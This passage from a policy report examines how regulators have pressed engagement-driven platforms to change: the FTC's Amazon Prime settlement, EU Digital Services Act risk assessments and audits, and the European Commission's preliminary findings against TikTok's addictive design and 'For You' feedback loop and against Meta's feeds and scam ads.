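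| April 2023 | Shortened Iliad in the United States | FTC about to sue |
| September 2023 | Still used the stacked button, according to the FTC | Lawsuit under way since June |
| From September 2025 | Had to follow the order's rules on screens | Settlement |

Amazon had therefore made several of the most visible changes after the FTC began investigating but before the lawsuit, so the settlement cannot have caused them. Lindsay's words support the FTC's claim that its pressure mattered. He asked Ghani for another look at the sign-up and cancellation processes because of press attention and "the risk of regulatory action in some countries". By contrast, Amazon introduced clearer pages in 2020, before any FTC demand, and withdrew them within months.

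Some of the order's terms probably did require Amazon to make new changes. The FTC described the stacked button as still in use in September 2023, so Amazon cannot have removed it "several years" before the settlement. Chun's finding about the sequence of the screens came only days before Amazon's statement. The shortened Iliad still took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone, down from six and eight.

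### The subscriber target

The order does not cover how Amazon measures Prime's success. Amazon may still set a target for subscribers, judge the department by it and test designs against it, as long as each design follows the rules. In the terms used for feeds, the settlement changed the interface and added constraints but left the objective the same.

The FTC itself raised this risk in 2023, arguing that Amazon still had an incentive to break the law because it pressed its staff to maintain subscriber numbers. It also said the company regarded changes to sign-up and cancellation as "two-way door" decisions, which it could reverse at any time. The order bars such reversals for ten years in the designs it names.

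In one of the 2020 memos, Amazon employees suggested judging sign-up pages by their effect on members' trust and the brand's reputation, not just by the number of new members. A target could also count only people who confirm after the trial that they want to stay. Such a measure would have its own gaps, but a clearer page would no longer automatically count as a failure.

Users got refunds, which is more than most of the other cases achieved for them, but the refunds do not show whether fewer people now join Prime by accident. Amazon could find out by asking departing members whether they had meant to sign up, as it used to. The order requires Amazon to keep records of complaints and refund requests, but not to repeat that survey or publish the results.

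### Epic Games and the "click to cancel" rule

The FTC had already brought a similar case against Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds over allegations that confusing buttons let players buy items with a single accidental press, and that Epic locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies. The order forbids Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their clear consent. This ban is broader than the Amazon order's list of banned elements, but compliance is harder to check from a screenshot. Like the Amazon order, it leaves the company free to maximize spending by other means.

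In October 2024 the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule, which required subscription sellers to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a legally required preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives. The court did not reject the idea, and the 2010 law still requires a simple way to cancel. But without the rule, the FTC has to argue in each case what "simple" means.

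If the FTC adopts a new rule in place of the failed one, the new rule will replace the settlement's requirements for Prime's screens while it is in force. A weaker rule would therefore loosen Amazon's duties before the ten years are up.

### How much such designs shift behaviour

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz ran randomised experiments on American adults for *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In the first, they offered participants a dubious identity-protection service. With a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns, such as a less direct way to decline, raised this to 25.8%, and aggressive ones that made people click through several screens raised it to 41.9%. More than half of the people who accepted in the mild group would therefore not have accepted with the plain choice.

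Those percentages do not apply directly to Prime, which many people want and which Amazon sells to regular customers. But the experiment makes it plausible that modest changes to buttons and wording changed sign-ups enough to threaten a department's targets. The aggressive designs also angered participants, while the mild ones provoked little backlash, so a company cannot rely on complaints to reveal mild ones.

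There is some evidence that when firms drop one design that steers users, they replace it with another. Amazon dropped its older single-page checkout in 2022, but the FTC alleged that the replacement offered Prime at several points and kept some of the misleading wording. Websites responded to European privacy law in a similar way. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 popular British sites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum conditions the researchers drew from the law. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Amazon must keep copies of every sign-up and cancellation screen it uses during the order's first five years, so the FTC could check for the same kind of substitution.

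## Risk assessments and audits under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to examine their products, including their recommender systems, for harm every year, pay an outside firm to check their compliance, and publish the results. This process could in principle put yearly pressure on companies to change what their recommender systems optimize for, without a scandal or lawsuit. The FTC, by contrast, needed years of demands, a leak and a court fight over documents to learn how Amazon judged its Prime screens.

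### The yearly cycle

Four articles of the Act set out the steps:

1. Under Article 34, the company assesses the systemic risks that arise from its service's design, operation and use. These include illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to minors or to people's physical and mental well-being. The company has to consider how its recommender system affects them.
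2. Under Article 35, it adopts "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Changing the recommender system is one of the options the Act lists.
3. Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations.
4. Under Article 42, the company sends the reports to regulators and publishes them, leaving out confidential information if it wishes.

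A company must also assess any new feature likely to affect these risks before launching it. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work together, drew on reports from 25 services for the year to February 2026. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine under the Act.

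Companies made their first assessments in 2023 but published none until November 2024. Reviewers therefore number the rounds differently, depending on whether they count assessments or publications.

The Act largely leaves it to companies to decide how they assess risks. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) points out that it does not specify how to conduct an assessment or which indicators would show that a system had infringed someone's rights. The law firm Slaughter and May writes that Articles 34 and 35 "rely on self-incrimination", because a company has to explain how its platform is bad for users while its main commercial incentive is to keep them engaged.

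### How companies rate their own risks

Most companies rate each risk twice. The inherent rating combines the severity of the harm with its probability before any safeguards, and the residual rating is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The difference is the company's own estimate of how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) found that Snapchat rated the severity of risks on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google published no scale. In its 2024 report, Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before safeguards, hate speech at tier 4, and copyright and similar infringements at tier 2. After safeguards, all three were at tier 2. Facebook's safeguards against child sexual abuse material may be that much stronger than its safeguards against the other two, but readers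 can't check this from the ratings. Edelman's theory of symbolic compliance would predict ratings like these.

### What an audit opinion covers

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A positive opinion on Article 34 means that the company assessed its risks as the law requires, not that users are safe or that the feed serves them well.

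Article 35 requires measures to be effective, so auditors have to judge whether the measures work. But the rules on evidence are loose. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) says that the evidence must be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and that the Act sets no specific threshold.

Solarova and colleagues examined how the first published audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed three narrow rules, which cover explaining recommender systems, advertising to minors and advertising that uses sensitive data. The auditors followed a general standard for assurance work whose techniques come from financial auditing. They inspect documents and code samples, watch staff carry out procedures, question managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat procedures themselves. These techniques suit a payment-approval system, which works the same way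 until somebody changes it, but checking a feed at one moment reveals much less because it responds to each user's behaviour. The audits also varied widely in method and technical depth, even on the same rule.

Relying on a company's own account of its system can mislead auditors. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research on the explanations TikTok gives users for recommending a video. The researchers ran accounts that had never posted a comment, but for 34% of the videos shown to them, the explanation was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that TikTok displayed explanations would have missed that some were false. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors test feeds with simulated accounts.

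They also warn that auditors may depend financially on the platforms they audit, though some audits still find against the platform. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument.

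Pornhub could refuse twice because an auditor cannot order a company to make changes. *Doing Audits Right?* explains that a company with a poor result must respond in an audit implementation report and undergo another audit. But the Act lets the company decline a recommendation if it gives reasons, and only the Commission can then compel it to act.

### What reviewers found in the published reports

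The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, reviewed the first published round of risk assessments, from 19 services, in *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025). It called the reports an important step towards transparency, but found that most of them concentrate on what users post and neglect the platform's own design. YouTube was an exception, naming behavioural addiction in children as a risk of its design. Its responses included break reminders, bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts, but it did not report whether they worked.

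Some measures did not match the risk. X acknowledged that heavy use of social media may increase depression and isolation, and responded with its policy against posts that encourage suicide or self-harm. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) points out that this policy does little about heavy use.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, followed Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube through three rounds, from 2023 to 2025. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) identifies five gaps:

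- The companies did not explain how they had identified each risk and judged its severity and probability.
- They paid too little attention to fundamental rights, including the rights that their own safeguards might harm.
- They left out the data needed to support their claims, or gave figures that did not bear on them.
- They listed consultations without showing how these had changed the assessment.
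- They paid little attention to differences between the EU's countries and languages.

X's appeal figures are weak evidence that its labels are accurate. X reported that users appealed about 2% of the posts whose reach it had restricted with a label, and that 1% of those appeals succeeded, which it took as evidence of roughly 99% accuracy. Out of 10,000 labelled posts, that means 200 appeals and two successes. The figures don't measure how many of the other 9,800 labels were wrong, or how many harmful posts X failed to label.

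TikTok reported that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. In the first half of 2025, it restored about 1.3 million of the roughly 3 million items that users had complained about. Both figures can be right, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are mistaken. ECNL criticizes TikTok's risk assessment for not discussing the difference between the two figures.

ECNL found the later reports better organised, and by the third round every platform except YouTube included a section on fundamental rights in its report, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content.

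Two more civil society groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy, reached a similar verdict on the reports published in late 2025. In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) they graded how companies handled risks to elections and public debate. The scale had five steps from "very weak" to "very strong", and no company scored above the middle grade, "limited", on any of four benchmarks. These two bear most closely on ranking:

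| Company | Examines its own design as a source of risk | Lets outsiders judge whether measures work |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Very weak |
| Google | Weak | Weak |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak |
| X | Limited | Weak |

The grades come from groups that campaign for stronger rules, and the reviewers saw only the published versions of the reports. The Commission may have received better evidence confidentially. But the reviewers agree on what is missing from the public reports, and anyone can confirm these omissions by reading them.

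### Evidence that the companies had the data

*Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares Meta's and TikTok's European reports with internal documents from American lawsuits. The comparison makes it unlikely that companies left out evidence of effectiveness because they had none.

TikTok's 2025 European report lists screen-time tools among its measures against excessive use. The American documents show that TikTok had tested such tools and measured an effect on minors of about 10 minutes a day on weekdays and 15 at weekends. They also show that TikTok's research and development chief could accept a 5% drop in the time minors and excessive users spent on the app, and that staff tracked the tools against this limit. Among users aged 13 to 17, the heaviest tenth spent more than four hours a day on TikTok, and 5% of four hours is 12 minutes.

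Amazon's Prime department faced a similar limit when it tried to make its sign-up pages clearer, because staff at both companies could help users only if doing so didn't hurt the main metric.

Plaintiffs selected most of these documents, some are several years old, and much of the data covers only American users, so the documents cannot establish how well TikTok's current tools work in Europe. They do show that TikTok was able to run the kind of test missing from its European report. Chapman and Steinberg also report that often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as break reminders and parental controls.

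### The European Board's two reports

The Act requires the European Board for Digital Services to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent risks and the best ways to reduce them. This report could give companies the standard that the Act lacks. Watolla examined the first one, from November 2025, and found that the Board had mainly compiled what companies and outside groups had already written. The Board had listed safeguards without judging whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, and had not compared how serious each risk was on different services.

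Watolla also argues, less convincingly, that the Board covered only harms that had already happened. The supporting quotation, that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", seems to mean the opposite.

The European Board for Digital Services' second report, from July 2026, has the same main weakness. The Board again declined to call any measure a "best" or even "good" practice, and stated that nothing in the report was guidance on compliance. It was more direct about causes, writing that recommender systems designed to maximise engagement and time spent may lead to compulsive use, and that business models with the same aim may lead companies to make riskier design choices.

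### TikTok's report on "Concentrated Content"

TikTok's 2025 assessment covers "Concentrated Content", a risk that comes directly from ranking. A teenager who lingers on one sad video may be shown many more, a pattern often called a rabbit hole. Each video may be harmless alone and within TikTok's rules, but a long series of them may be harmful. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see and harm their well-being.

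Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, sets out the ratings:

| Step | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk, before safeguards | Medium-High |
| Residual risk, after safeguards | Medium |

These ratings apply to the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes excessive use, comparing oneself with others, and dangerous challenges. The drop from Medium-High to Medium could therefore reflect progress on dangerous challenges and none on repetition. TikTok gives minors and adults the same ratings.

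TikTok's main safeguard against repetition is what it calls dispersion models. These identify videos on themes that its rules allow but that may cause problems if someone watches many of them, such as borderline extreme dieting or accounts of mental illness. The feed then avoids recommending a series of similar ones. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, writing only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

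That missing detail matters because TikTok's description fits two rules with different effects. Suppose that without dispersion a girl's next 20 videos would be ten about sadness in a row, then ten about other things. A rule against showing two sad videos in a row would cut the longest run from ten to one, but she would still see all ten. A rule allowing at most three sad videos in every 20 would cut the number she sees to three.

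TikTok supports its residual rating with figures on videos it removed. Between July 2024 and March 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its rules on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its rules on dangerous activities and challenges, all after reports from users. But dispersion applies to videos that break no rule. In the example, TikTok could remove every forbidden video and the girl would still see the same ten. A higher count of removals could also mean that users uploaded more harmful videos.

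Figures on the use of its tools have a different weakness. By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out videos with particular words or hashtags. This shows that people wanted to change what they saw, but not whether the feed became less repetitive. The total would include someone who blocked spoilers for a television series, as well as a teenager who blocked one word for sadness and continued to get videos that used another.

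To measure repetition, TikTok could count how often its feed shows a user several videos on one of these themes within a set period, for example an hour. It could then turn dispersion off for a small random group, if it judged that safe, or compare a stricter setting with the current one. Isola likewise argues that dispersion's effectiveness depends on how often and for how long people see such sequences. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its safeguards inadequate.

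### Scam advertisements at Meta

Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms are a simpler test of the process, because judging them doesn't require working out what users would want on reflection. By 2024 Meta had added a category called "Deceptive and Misleading" to its Facebook and Instagram assessments, covering attempts to defraud users. The Act did not list this category separately, so Meta named the problem more explicitly than it had to.

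On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding, a provisional view that the company can contest, that Meta had broken the Act over deceptive advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), millions of these ads had been shown billions of times to users in the EU. Some used AI-generated or altered images of public figures to suggest that those figures had profited from an investment. Users who clicked typically reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

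The Commission concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of this risk or studied the scammers' repeated tactics. It also concluded that Meta had not done enough to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk, or given users adequate tools to report them. The risk had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments.

The Commission's announcement does not include the rating for each year, and Meta can still reply to the evidence. If the finding stands, Meta identified a serious harm and reassessed it year after year without adequately reducing it. A company that earns money from advertising has less reason to act quickly than its users do, and the yearly reports did not make up for that weaker incentive. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

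The Commission suggested that Meta verify who its advertisers are, make it easy to report many suspect ads at once, exchange warnings with banks, train its reviewers better and improve detection. These steps would keep more scams out of the auction but would not change how Meta's system chooses among the remaining ads.

### Changes that followed the assessments

The process has changed what companies examine. After the Commission published detailed guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, most companies began comparing their practices with them. Snapchat added to its 2026 assessment the risks that children under 13 would get access and that criminals would recruit minors. Meta stated that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Google added risks concerning people who turn to AI while thinking about suicide or who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir take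 these changes from the companies' own reports. The response to the guidelines suggests that companies adjust more readily when regulators tell them what to look for.

There is less evidence that the process changed the products. The Board's second report lists protective defaults for minors, such as switching off infinite scrolling and autoplay, among the measures companies described. These interface changes may well help, but the companies may have made them for other reasons. YouTube, for example, introduced break reminders in 2018, before the Act existed. Bernard (2025) also warns in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* that a platform may have had a measure in place before first reporting it.

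Companies have also withdrawn measures they had listed. X had cited its blocking feature as a protection against gender-based violence, then changed it in 2024 to let blocked people read a user's public posts. Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. According to Bernard, Meta stated in its next report that it had first assessed the risks and adopted suitable safeguards. The assessment did not prevent the change, though it may have made it less harmful.

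### The reports as evidence for enforcement

Supporters can reasonably argue that the reports matter most as evidence for later cases. A company that has described a risk in writing can't easily claim that it was unaware of the risk. Leaving the risk out or assessing it carelessly is itself a breach of Article 34. The Commission cited TikTok's 2023 and 2024 assessments when it opened an investigation into the company over Romania's 2024 presidential election.

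The strongest example so far is AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, which the Commission fined €550 million on 20 July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products such as unsafe toys and counterfeit clothing. Ernicke's *Digital Services Act* reports that AliExpress underestimated the number of illegal listings because it relied on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. ECNL found similar weaknesses in the social media companies' reports, so the fine gives those companies a financial reason to choose better measures.

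The Commission had already fined another marketplace, Temu, €200 million for similar breaches (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called its own fine disproportionate and said it had invested heavily in risk assessment and product safety. It had until 20 October to submit a plan to fix the breach. No published measurement yet shows whether its customers now encounter fewer dangerous products.

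Using the reports as evidence also gives a company's lawyers reason to keep them vague, because investigators can use a candid description of its problems against it. The AliExpress fine partly counters this incentive, because it shows that a company can also be fined for a poor assessment.

### Whether any assessment changed a ranking objective

No assessment under the Act is publicly known to have changed what a feed or an advertising system maximises. TikTok's dispersion models come closest, since they affect which videos the feed shows, but they limit the results of engagement-based ranking without replacing it. The other documented changes are to defaults, user controls, moderation and the lists of risks.

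The Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy found that recommender systems were the part of the reports outsiders could assess least. Companies describe these systems only in general terms, so a company could have changed its system's objective without outsiders noticing.

The Commission could press for such a change under the Act, since Article 35 covers recommender systems and the Board has now identified maximising engagement as a possible source of harm. The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that assessments include the main goals of product design teams, the combined results of their experiments, and surveys of users' experiences. If TikTok had to publish this information, regulators could see a rule such as the 5% limit on lost viewing time before they accepted screen-time tools as a safeguard.

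## The European Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Commission can open formal proceedings and demand internal documents and data without waiting for platforms to correct themselves through yearly reports. If the company then offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Otherwise it sends preliminary findings, the company examines the evidence and replies, and the European Board for Digital Services gives its view. The Commission can decide that the company broke the Act and fine it only after these steps.

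By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of its cases about how TikTok's and Meta's feeds hold people's attention.

| Date | Company | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Rewards for using TikTok Lite | Binding commitments |
| December 2025 | X | Checkmark, advertising repository, researchers' access to data | Decision and fine |
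| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary |
| July 2026 | TikTok | Safety of minors' accounts | Preliminary |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Repetition in the "For You" feed | Preliminary |

### Vouchers for watching videos

In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards scheme in France and Spain through TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April because TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, and warned that it might order TikTok to suspend the scheme. TikTok did so two days later. It then committed to withdraw the scheme from the EU and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.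 The Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened the case.

The Commission quickly got what it wanted, but TikTok gave up little, since the scheme was a few weeks old and ran in only two EU countries. The commitment was also much easier to enforce than one about ranking, because anyone can see whether an app is handing out vouchers. TikTok continued to train its main feed on how long people watched.

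### The first fine under the Act

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. X had sold its blue checkmark to anyone, although users could take it to mean that X had verified who was behind the account. The Commission also found that X's public repository of advertisements was inadequate and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data.

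These breaches resemble the deception cases that the FTC finds easiest to win. An investigator can compare what the checkmark implies with what X checks, or try to search the repository. To show that a feed harms its users, the Commission needs evidence of what it shows them over time and how that affects them. Better access could help outside researchers collect this evidence, but the decision did not require X to change its ranking.

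### Infinite scroll and autoplay

On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's design was addictive, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constantly rewarding users with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of such use in its risk assessment, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

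The Commission also judged TikTok's existing safeguards too weak. Users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls took time and skill to set up. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. TikTok planned to challenge the findings, which it called "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

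On 10 July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, and told Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, put the maximum fine at around $12 billion, or 6% of Meta's 2025 turnover. Two weeks later the Commission criticised TikTok over minors' accounts. According to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), minors could make their accounts public, and the feed could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any other user.

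Most of these demands concern the interface or add constraints, and leave the order of the videos unchanged. The February request to adapt the recommender system could have changed that order, but the Commission did not explain in its announcement what the adapted system should do.

### The loop in the "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026, the Commission issued more precise preliminary findings, on the "For You" feed itself. It objected to a feedback loop in which the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says this can be harmful when the repeated videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

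The loop can show a user more and more of a subject even if she never asks for it. Suppose one in ten videos in a teenager's feed is about dieting, and she watches each of those for twice as long as each of the others. If each update allocates places in the feed in proportion to the time she spent on each subject, the ratio of dieting videos to others doubles with every update.

| Update | Dieting videos to others | Dieting videos as a share of the feed |
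|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Second | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Third | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Fourth | 16 to 9 | 64% |

She has not searched for dieting or liked a single video about it. TikTok's real system uses many more signals and has safeguards against repetition, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The loop is hard to distinguish from good service because the same arithmetic would give a keen cook more recipes.

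*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of what officials told journalists about the investigation. The officials had obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed around 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". One such video may be harmless, but an official described chains of hundreds or even thousands. One official said the investigators had not really needed access to the exact algorithm because they had enough information without it.

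The Commission is sensibly keeping its test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, but this prevents outside researchers from checking how often real users enter such chains, or how much the videos themselves worsen anyone's health. People who already feel low may seek out sad videos, so a link between viewing and distress would not by itself show which came first. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and challenge this evidence in its reply.

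### Why the Commission judged the safeguards ineffective

TikTok had three main measures against repetitive recommendations. Its risk report describes one called dispersion, which is meant to space out or replace similar videos on sensitive themes. Users can also refresh the feed, which is supposed to reset their recommendations, or mark a video as "not interested".

The Commission found that dispersion did not sufficiently reduce how often TikTok recommended similar videos. TikTok's published report did not measure this outcome.

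According to the Commission, refreshing helped only briefly. Lawyers for New York State make a similar allegation in a lawsuit against TikTok, reported by Novak Jones (2026) in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*. They claim TikTok told users that the tool, called "Algo Refresh", would reset their recommendations, when it changed them only temporarily. TikTok has broadly denied the state's allegations. One would expect a temporary effect if the tool clears a user's history but the feed continues to learn from viewing time. In the dieting example, a refresh would return the share to 10%, and four updates later it would again be 64%.

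The Commission's finding about TikTok's "not interested" button is the most relevant to the feed's objective. The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the Commission concluded pressing the button may not be enough to change the feed, because TikTok prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

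An independent audit supports part of this finding and complicates the rest. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app. They worked in three phases of 200 videos each:

1. An account searched for one topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed while skipping everything else.
2. The researchers copied the account's feed history into several new accounts. Some then skipped videos on the topic. Others watched each one and afterwards marked it "not interested".
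3. Half of the copies continued as before. The other half stopped signalling disinterest and went back to watching the topic.

The copies began with identical viewing histories, so Kaplan and colleagues could trace later differences in their feeds to what each copy did next. They repeated the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting.

Skipping videos and pressing the button to signal disinterest both reduced the topic's share of the feed, and the button usually worked better. That is a point in TikTok's favour, because the accounts watched the videos before pressing the button, and the taps had an effect even though the viewing time signalled interest. But when accounts went back to watching the videos, the topic dominated many of their feeds again. This was more common for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. Northeastern University (2026) notes that TikTok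 regulates gambling videos more closely, which may be part of the reason.

The audit and the Commission's finding can both be right. Suppose that at each update, pressing the button cuts a user's ratio of dieting videos to a quarter, while continued watching doubles it. The ratio then halves at each update while she keeps pressing the button, but doubles at each update if she only watches. A control like this suits someone who is bored with a subject better than someone trying to break a habit, since a person with an eating disorder may well go back to such videos in a bad week.

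### Removing viewing time from the score

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. The first two would change the algorithm's objective. Officials told reporters that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before, and that they knew of no regulator elsewhere that had.

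The earlier example of two videos shows the difference. A feed that added the user's verdict with a weight of 20 still put video A first, by 46 to 41. If TikTok had to remove the seconds of expected viewing from the score (40 for A and 25 for B), A would score 6 and B 16. B would win at any positive weight on the user's verdict, so the company could not satisfy the demand with a token adjustment.

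The demand also means that the Commission does not have to decide which legal videos people should see. Dispersion needs a list of sensitive themes that someone has to keep updating as trends change. A feed that gave priority to stated wishes could stop showing dieting videos to a girl who had asked it to, without such a list.

This may well not be enough. TikTok could still rank by likes, shares and comments, which reward some of the same videos. It could also predict whether someone will finish a video, which is close to measuring viewing time. The Commission would have to settle in a final decision whether such a prediction counts as viewing time.

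Explicit signals also have weaknesses. Most people watch far more videos than they rate, so TikTok would have less information about its users, and almost none about new ones. Someone who is unwell may ask for the videos that make the illness worse. Such signals had side effects in both the Twitter simulation and Facebook's survey-based formula of 2018.

Regular testing could catch such effects if it measured what happened to users as well as whether the signals had changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of improvement depends on corrections arriving before the system has moved far. The Commission opened this investigation on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and took more than 32 months to reach a provisional view. If it takes as long to notice the next problem, a whole cohort of teenagers will have used the feed by then.

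TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says that they distort its platform's architecture (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok did not identify the alleged errors in its public statement, but it can do so in its written reply to the Commission. Kaplan and colleagues' results support the claim that users have some control, but not that this control is "intuitive", because users can reach the "not interested" button only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

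### The users who did not get the safety feature

TikTok may already have much of the evidence needed to judge one of its safeguards. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (The Next Web, 2026) summarises an August 2026 Bloomberg report on a confidential document that TikTok wrote in March 2023. In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with potentially harmful videos, but kept 10% of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. According to Bloomberg, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed was less "sticky", meaning less able to keep people using the app.

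In a letter to TikTok, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal point out that the company announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos (U.S. Senate, 2026). It did not disclose that it was withholding this protection from some users, including minors.

One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers examined the 7,563 videos he had seen in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. They found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but didn't break TikTok's rules, and that almost 10% did. They wrote that the company's protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

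These figures cannot show that the feature would have saved him. Nobody knows what his feed would have contained with the protection on, or how he would have responded to it. For the average user, though, a control group can answer questions that Europe's risk reports left open. TikTok could compare the two groups in several ways:

- The difference in how often people saw long runs of similar videos would show whether the feature reduced repetition.
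- The difference in viewing time would show what the protection cost the company.
- Surveys given to both groups, with questions about sleep or mood for example, could show whether people felt better.

Each group had millions of people, so even a small average effect would be detectable if TikTok assigned them at random. The senators asked TikTok for the full results, including any difference in exposure to harmful repetition, by 1 September 2026. A useful answer would compare the groups on both that exposure and engagement. Bloomberg's account mentions only the interest in engagement, and the underlying document remains under court seal.

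TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that it had since refined its testing. In a court filing, the company confirmed running tests in which some users continue to get the original version, but denied that these tests make the platform less safe for those users (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

Companies need comparisons to learn whether a safeguard works, but a former leader of TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the control group in this test was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. TikTok's own reviewers recommended keeping the group below 1% of users and ending the test after seven days.

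However, a week may be too short to detect harm that builds up over months. TikTok could instead compare two strengths of the same protection, so that every user has some, or introduce a new safeguard in stages and measure the effect of each stage. It could also agree in advance to stop the test as soon as the unprotected group fares worse.

New York's lawsuit alleges that in another experiment, in 2023, TikTok gave thousands of users who had asked for Algo Refresh, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. They believed it was working. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the real version to study time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager objected in an internal chat that a placebo group conflicted with a feature that was about "algorithm transparency and control". TikTok says it regularly tests new features to understand how they work.

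### The right to a feed without profiling

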